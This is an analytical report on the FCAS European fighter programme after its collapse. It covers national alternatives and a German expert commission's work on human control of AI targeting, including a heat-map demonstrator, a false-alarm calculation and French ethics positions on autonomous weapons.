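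Dumont treats IBM's part in this work as a weakness of CFSN, because an American law, the CLOUD Act, can require American companies to hand over data they manage. The concern is reasonable for the older development platform if IBM controls any of the data. It is less clear that the concern applies to CFSN, since The Next Web's list of subcontractors does not include IBM. That would depend on who runs the older platform and whether CFSN's developers use it.

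In June, Germany had not decided how to obtain its next crewed fighter. Sprenger reports that Defence Minister Boris Pistorius set out three options: buying more F-35s, joining the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme GCAP, or supporting a project led by Airbus with other companies. Airbus and seven other firms formed Team Gen 6 to lobby for a new European aircraft. CFSN would have to connect to a different fighter under each option, and Germany would have the least control over the fighter's software with the F-35.

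### Spain's position

In Spain, Indra, Airbus Spain, Grupo Oesia, GMV, ITP and Sener asked their government in June to keep funding sixth-generation fighter technology. Like the German group, they wanted to work in a multinational team, which could mean joining GCAP or bringing in Sweden's Saab. Their request does not amount to a decision by the Spanish government.

Archambault says that the French and German governments had sidelined Spain in the dispute and that the Spanish government was happy to accept this. Yet Spain had a substantial interest in the outcome, because Indra led the sensors pillar and was a partner on the cloud. Germany's stated aim after the break was to continue the remaining pillars with both France and Spain. If the cloud became purely Franco-German, it would be unclear what would happen to Indra's part.

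### France's Rafale, drones and next fighter

France's alternatives also predate the collapse. In November 2025 Dassault and Thales formed a strategic partnership on AI. Table.Media's *FCAS: Thales and Dassault set up cloud competition* (2025) describes their planned product as a rival to the combat cloud. If that is right, Thales was preparing a competitor to a system on which it was also the French partner. This could have been insurance in case FCAS failed, but it would also have given Thales less to lose from that failure.

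Dassault Aviation says it has tested two new French AI algorithms in flight on a Rafale. A flight test goes further than a partnership announcement, but this is the company's account of its own test. Running two algorithms on one aircraft is also far short of linking many aircraft in a network.

The main French project for the coming years is the F5 version of the Rafale. In April 2026, two months before Germany withdrew from the joint fighter, the DGA's head, Patrick Pailloux, told deputies that work on it would begin that year. He described it as effectively a new aircraft inside a familiar airframe (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 56*, 2026). It would have a new radar and other sensors, and an engine with nine tonnes of thrust instead of seven. The government's revised military spending plan set aside €3.4 billion for combat aviation, including missiles.

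Pailloux also wanted the DGA to impose digital standards on manufacturers so that the state could add sensors, retrieve data and connect systems without negotiating a new contract with the original supplier each time. He admitted that France had long failed to do so. His aim resembles that of the government-owned architecture in CFSN, but the two countries could still build incompatible systems if each sets its own standards. State ownership would make it easier to agree on a common interface, because neither government would need a manufacturer's permission to change its own.

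In September the DGA awarded the first five F5 preparation contracts to Dassault, Safran, Thales and the missile maker MBDA, according to *Ça s'accélère grandement pour le futur Rafale F5 français* (Boero, 2026). Full development was due to start by the end of 2026. *France Accelerates Rafale F5 Upgrade After Collapse Of FCAS Next-Gen Fighter Project* (Newdick, 2026) presents the F5 and its accompanying drones as the way to sustain French combat aviation deep into the 2030s. On 2 November the DGA delivered a Rafale to its flight test centre as a flying laboratory for the new version. *Rafale F5* (Lausson, 2026) reports that this test aircraft will not be fully ready until 2028. Tran gives 2032 as the planned service date for the F5 itself.

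France has left the choice of drone more open. Pailloux said in April that the budget gave priority to the F5 but kept some money for aircraft to escort it. In October Vautrin told the Senate that France was considering all candidate concepts, according to Großwald's *France Opens the Rafale F5's Combat-Drone Escort to All Candidate Concepts* (2026). The government had issued an international request for information, a way to learn what companies could offer without committing to buy anything.

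Aviation Week's *France Broadens CCA Ambitions With 2028 Rafale Trial* reports that the air force will use a Rafale in its 2028 trial with a combat drone. The Rafale F5 is not due until 2032, so the trial will have to use an existing Rafale or a test aircraft, but it will come early enough to influence the F5's design.

The next crewed fighter is a longer and much more expensive project. Lausson (2026), in *Successeur du Rafale*, reports that the ministry plans to begin work in 2027 towards a flying prototype and to start developing the production aircraft in 2029. France still aims to have the aircraft by about 2040.

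Whether France can afford the project alone is disputed. Trappier said in March 2026 that a new fighter would cost less than €50 billion. IRIS estimates that a purely French programme would cost close to €100 billion at the very least for about a hundred aircraft, or €1 billion each. That is more than three times the unit cost IRIS gives for the American F-22 (about €320 million) and also far above its figure for the Rafale (about €280 million), and the institute does not show how it reached the estimate. Trappier was promoting a project that his company would lead, and his total is hard to judge without knowing how many aircraft it covers.

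Even the lower figure would be a heavy burden for a country with a public deficit above 5% of GDP. One analyst told Tran that India or the United Arab Emirates, both Rafale customers, could become partners. They might reduce the cost to France by helping pay for development, but they may also want a share of the technology and a say in the design, as Germany did.

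## Expert deliberation: responsibility for AI in FCAS

Airbus's plan to let operators veto the AI's recommendations did not settle how much real control a person would have. The expert commission that Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE founded in Germany spent several years on such questions. Its German name is AG Technikverantwortung, roughly "working group on responsibility for technology", and it publishes as the FCAS Forum. It first met in September 2019. Janes reported that it launched publicly on 14 May 2020 with 17 experts and would continue as long as the programme.

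### The commission and its main principle

The participant lists in the FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* include officials from the German defence and foreign ministries, air force officers, Airbus's chief FCAS engineer, arms control researchers, an international lawyer, two theologians and a novelist. Political foundations and think tanks also sent people. When Fraunhofer FKIE announced the commission, it called it independent and said its members were unpaid and answered only to their conscience. The members planned to meet twice a year and publish their minutes.

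In November 2020, 18 members signed the FCAS Forum's joint article *Ethics of defence*. They assumed that FCAS would be militarily pointless without a high level of automation, and asked "how can we ensure that an automated decision remains a human decision?" They wanted to give the system's developers ethical requirements and a procedure for meeting them, an approach the commission called "ethics by design". The signatories include Frank Sauer and Anja Dahlmann, political scientists who study arms control and autonomous weapons, as well as Airbus managers and the general in charge of FCAS at the German defence ministry. Agreement across such a group is informative, but because the members accepted automation at the outset, their discussions could not test whether FCAS should do without it.

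Much of the debate is about the human's place in the "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop takes part in each decision to engage a target, while a human on the loop supervises as the system decides and acts, and can step in. Airbus's two arrangements for the cloud, validation and veto, roughly correspond to these roles.

The commission's founders were Florian Keisinger, who ran the FCAS campaign at Airbus, and Wolfgang Koch, chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE. In their April 2020 article, *Defence and responsibility*, they wrote that weapons may only be used under the control of a human operator, but they did not insist on a human in the loop who approves every shot. They considered responsibility more fundamental than whether a human is in or on the loop. In their view, automated decisions can be justifiable when people are too slow or there is too much data, provided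 that humans have set the rules. Someone must also be able to judge whether those rules suit the mission at hand, and pilots must know what lies behind them.

In July 2026, a month after the joint fighter programme ended, the commission's website still listed no meeting later than 31 March 2023. Members may have met since then without publishing anything.

### The checklist for trustworthy AI

Engineers at Airbus wrote the commission's most detailed technical text. In *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, Azzano, Boria and colleagues examined how ethical and legal demands would affect the system's design. They used the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which an expert group set up by the European Commission had written with civilian AI in mind. It has 131 questions in seven groups, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability.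 Examples in slides for the FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021) include whether independent third parties can audit the system and whether its makers keep checking that users understand its decisions.

The engineers identified eight uses of AI in FCAS. They considered three relatively uncritical ethically: training operators, reducing maintenance and other life-cycle costs, and detecting cyberattacks. The other five could become critical if people misused them or if human control was too weak: mission planning, target recognition, building the shared tactical picture, flying swarms, and assessing threats and aiming weapons. The engineers declined to sort the uses strictly into good and bad because they depend on one another. Mission planning software, for example, may draw directly on the tactical picture, so an error in an apparently harmless function can end up in an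 attack plan.

They then tried two of the checklist's seven groups of questions, transparency and accountability, on a single use case, target recognition. About 90% of those questions were fully applicable. That figure measures how relevant the questions are, not how well the design meets them. The shortened public version of the paper gives no scores or individual answers, and it leaves out the questions on human oversight, although human control was the commission's central principle.

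Some members criticised the paper when they discussed it on 30 April 2021. According to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021), one objection was that the checklist was general enough to apply equally to Facebook, and that nobody could derive a design from it. The suggested remedy was to study particular uses closely with pilots and other operators.

The engineers left a long list of open problems. Faster decisions might escalate a fight, because each side would fear losing its chance to act. An enemy could mislead even very capable algorithms with old-fashioned deception. Nobody had yet defined what human control should mean when a drone releases a weapon, loses its data link or comes across an unplanned target. The paper has still had some influence outside Germany. The European Defence Agency's *TAID White Paper* (2025) gives it a separate entry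 in a list that also covers work by the OECD and the American standards institute NIST.

The commission also looked at IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design. It seemed closer to what the members wanted because it describes a process that engineers can follow. But the FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) warned that the standard might not fully apply to FCAS, and the members heard reasons for the same doubt at their March 2023 meeting.

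### The target recognition demonstrator

In August 2021 Airbus hired Fraunhofer FKIE and a Munich company, Data Machine Intelligence Solutions, to build a demonstrator for trying out AI in a simulated attack. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Explainable AI* (2021) says former fighter pilots, Airbus engineers and members of the commission would work on it. The aim was to lay the foundations for certifying FCAS and approving it on ethical grounds.

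The user plays the operator of a drone that flies ahead of the main force to look for enemy air defences. The main target is the SA-22, a Russian missile and gun system on a heavy four-axle truck. It can be ready for action within five minutes and fire four to six seconds after acquiring a target. Software may mistake it for a construction vehicle in images taken from above, and its crew can cover it with a tarpaulin.

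*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a demonstrator in which Airbus's pilot training software generates a video of military vehicles among civilian buildings. An Airbus classifier marks the objects it identifies as air defences, and the user confirms each one, rejects it or flags it for further investigation. To help the user decide, the screen shows a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the classifier's output.

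The heat map comes from a method called LIME. It makes many altered copies of an image, for instance by hiding patches of it, and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simple model to those outputs to estimate how much each patch mattered. LIME needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, which suited the developers because Airbus supplied the classifier as a black box.

A heat map shows the user where the classifier found its evidence. If that is the road beside the truck, the user has grounds to distrust the result. Even if it is the radar, the user still does not know whether the object is an SA-22. Slides by Grohs and Koch (2023), in *Ethics by Design für FCAS*, describe AI as too complex to understand fully, and explanations as a way to judge whether a result is plausible.

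An early version also showed a percentage for each object, which caused an argument at the commission's meeting in October 2021. According to the minutes (FCAS Forum, 2021), 80% seemed high to some people and low to others. Someone on the legal side commented that rules of engagement never set a percentage at which an operator may confirm a target; the operator has to be sure and is legally responsible. Someone on the operator's side replied that pilots already act on probabilities, for example in fog or under stress.

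The demonstrator collected users' reactions, but Osswald and colleagues report no results from tests with users and do not say whether the heat maps helped anyone make fewer mistakes. Members had asked in 2021 whether such a tool would lower the error rate or create new errors. To find out, researchers would have to give pilots the same scenes with no AI, with AI alone and with AI plus explanations, and compare their mistakes and speed. Even good results on simulated video would leave real camouflage, conflicting sensors and broken data links untested.

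### Why a confirm button is not enough

A calculation with illustrative figures, not FCAS data, shows why the percentages are hard to interpret. Suppose a drone's camera sees 1,000 objects, of which 20 are real threats. The classifier correctly identifies 95% of the threats and 95% of the harmless objects.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless objects | 49 | 931 | 980 |
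| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 alarms are true, or about 28%. An operator who confirmed every alarm would approve attacks on 49 harmless objects, even though the software is 95% accurate. Harmless objects are so common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were threats, the same classifier would flag 190 threats and 40 harmless objects, and 83% of its alarms would be true. The operator therefore needs to know how common threats are in the area as well as how accurate the software is.

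A second source of evidence can filter out most false alarms. If the operator checked all 68 alarms against intercepted radar signals, and this check was also right 95% of the time, it would confirm about 18 of the threats and only two or three of the harmless objects. Roughly 88% of the confirmed alarms would then be true. As with sensor fusion, this works only if the two sources' errors are independent. A heat map does not meet that condition because it comes from the same classifier and the same image. The demonstrator's developers were considering combining the video with signals intelligence, which would have been closer to an independent check.

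However, checking the 68 alarms at 30 seconds each would take 34 minutes. In April 2021 the commission heard that 30 seconds was a very unrealistic time for a decision in an aircraft, and that three to five seconds was more usual. At four seconds each, the checks would take under five minutes, but four seconds is hardly enough to look at a heat map and compare it with anything else.

### The French position

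France dealt with the same issues through its own institutions. The armed forces ministry's defence ethics committee, the Comité d'éthique de la défense, issued its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* on 29 April 2021. The committee separates weapons that automate only low-level functions from those that automate critical decisions, and regards the automation of decisions and command as the real break with the past.

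The committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, known in French as SALA. According to SD Québec (2021), it did so because such weapons would break the chain of command, conflict with a constitutional principle on the free disposal of the armed forces, offer no assurance of compliance with humanitarian law, and violate military ethics. The committee accepted SALIA, lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, because humans can take back control of them. The ministry promised to study the opinion and, according to ActuIA, condemned any wish to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons.

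Germany was close to this position. In June 2021 the two governments proposed at the UN weapons talks in Geneva that states renounce lethal weapons operating completely outside a human chain of command and accept conditions on those with partial autonomy. This suggests that a shared rule for FCAS was politically possible. Such a rule would have settled little about the cloud, though, because it would have permitted almost every design under discussion, including Airbus's veto arrangement.

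By July 2026 the emphasis in France had moved towards speed. In their Senate report on drones and AI, Le Gleut and colleagues accept a human on the loop, who sets the objectives, the rules of engagement and the limits in space and time, then supervises and can stop the system. They cite a January 2025 opinion in which the ethics committee expected intense wars and mass attacks to require more automation. They prefer the French term "appropriate" human control to "meaningful" human control, the term common in international debates, which they consider less practical. They recommend developing increasingly autonomous systems for defensive purposes, particularly for shooting down drones, without adding rules that would cause a technological delay.

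The senators have a good case on drone defence, where an attack may involve more drones than people can handle one by one and the targets are machines. Their case is weaker for a strike on a crewed vehicle, possibly near civilians. The summary of *La guerre des drones* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026) also presents "fire-and-forget" missiles as SALIA already in service, while noting that nobody can redirect them after launch. A missile that nobody can stop does not have a human on the loop in the senators' own sense. Human control then lies in choosing the target before firing, so the quality of the information at that moment matters even more.

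The senators mention in their report that several sources blamed targeting errors by Maven, an American system made by Palantir, for the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. They do not judge who was responsible, but they use the case to warn of the dangers of incomplete or outdated data. Explanations like the German demonstrator's heat maps would be little help here, because they cannot show that a building's use has changed.

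France had no publicly known counterpart to the German commission within FCAS. The ethics committee advises the minister on defence in general. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, has a unit called SANGRIA that evaluates algorithms for military systems. The unit assesses the whole system, including the means of supervising it and taking back control. This is closer to testing a design than anything the German commission did, but the senators do not connect the unit's work with FCAS.

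### Objections to the commission

The most obvious complaint is that Airbus, a contractor with a commercial interest in the outcome, founded the body that was to examine its product. In SLDinfo's *FCAS Expert Commission on the Responsible Use of Technologies* (2020), Dirk Hoke, the head of Airbus's defence division, said that FCAS had to be exportable, and Fraunhofer's president called trustworthiness a condition for bringing AI to market. In the engineers' paper, Airbus answers that the company building the system has direct influence over its technical features. That is a good reason to include Airbus, but a ministry or parliament could have set up the body and invited Airbus to take part.

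The presence of critics is a partial safeguard. In the FCAS Forum's *Experts panel*, Sauer writes that he wants technology used to the full while humans keep control and responsibility, and Dahlmann says she is interested in how people exercise control over weapons. Neither of them endorses a particular design there. The published minutes contain real disagreement, including the attack on the checklist, so the organisers did not hide dissent. But the minutes rarely name speakers, so a reader usually cannot tell whether an objection came from an arms control researcher or an Airbus engineer.

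The commission was also almost entirely German, although FCAS is a three-nation programme. *Meaningful Human Control and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, an outside critique from 2024, calls it "a purely German affair", which is accurate apart from a small Spanish presence. The founders had always intended to bring in France and Spain, and a Spanish colonel, Luis Villar, attended in October 2021. At that meeting, members heard that France had "its own procedures and formats" and hoped that the discussions would converge. The participant lists include nobody from the DGA, Dassault or Thales. The work came closest to a French audience in June 2021, when an Airbus engineer presented the checklist work at a French conference on AI and defence (Carron (2021), in *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS*).

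This mattered because the DGA signed the joint contracts. A rule on human control would have bound the companies only if the three states had put it into their requirements, and the commission had no power to make them do so. Although Airbus's chief engineer and successive heads of FCAS at the German ministry took part, the minutes of its meetings from 2021 to 2023 record no requirement that the partners adopted. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) records that members at the last of these meetings were still asking which tasks humans should take over and where the system needed their control. Such discussions are good evidence of people's reasons and of where lawyers, officers and engineers agree, but showing that a design complies would take a written requirement and a test against it.

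The 2024 critique goes further and argues that human control of such a system cannot be meaningful. Operators who use all the background checks on offer lose most of the speed that automation was supposed to provide, and those who skip them have to trust the machine. People also tend to accept what a computer recommends, which is known as automation bias, and neither training nor a second operator reliably prevents this. A precise figure such as 83% may make the bias worse by looking objective. Changing the alarm threshold does not solve the problem either, because a lower threshold produces more false alarms and a higher one misses more real threats.

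The commission replied that good design can give people more time. If satellites and other sensors find possible targets earlier, and software flies the aircraft, the pilot can concentrate on the doubtful cases. This is convincing for a fixed radar that planners have watched for days, but less so for an SA-22 that has just driven out of a wood. The critics claim too much when they conclude that real control seems unfeasible even if armed forces give up the extra speed. In the illustrative calculation, an operator with time and an independent source could reject nearly all the false alarms.

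Both sides cite Patriot, an American air defence system. The commission's minutes used it in 2022 and 2023 as proof that automation could work for 30 years without raising significant issues, with humans performing the critical functions. During the Iraq War, Patriot shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, both times with human operators, and the critique cites research that blames this partly on automation bias.
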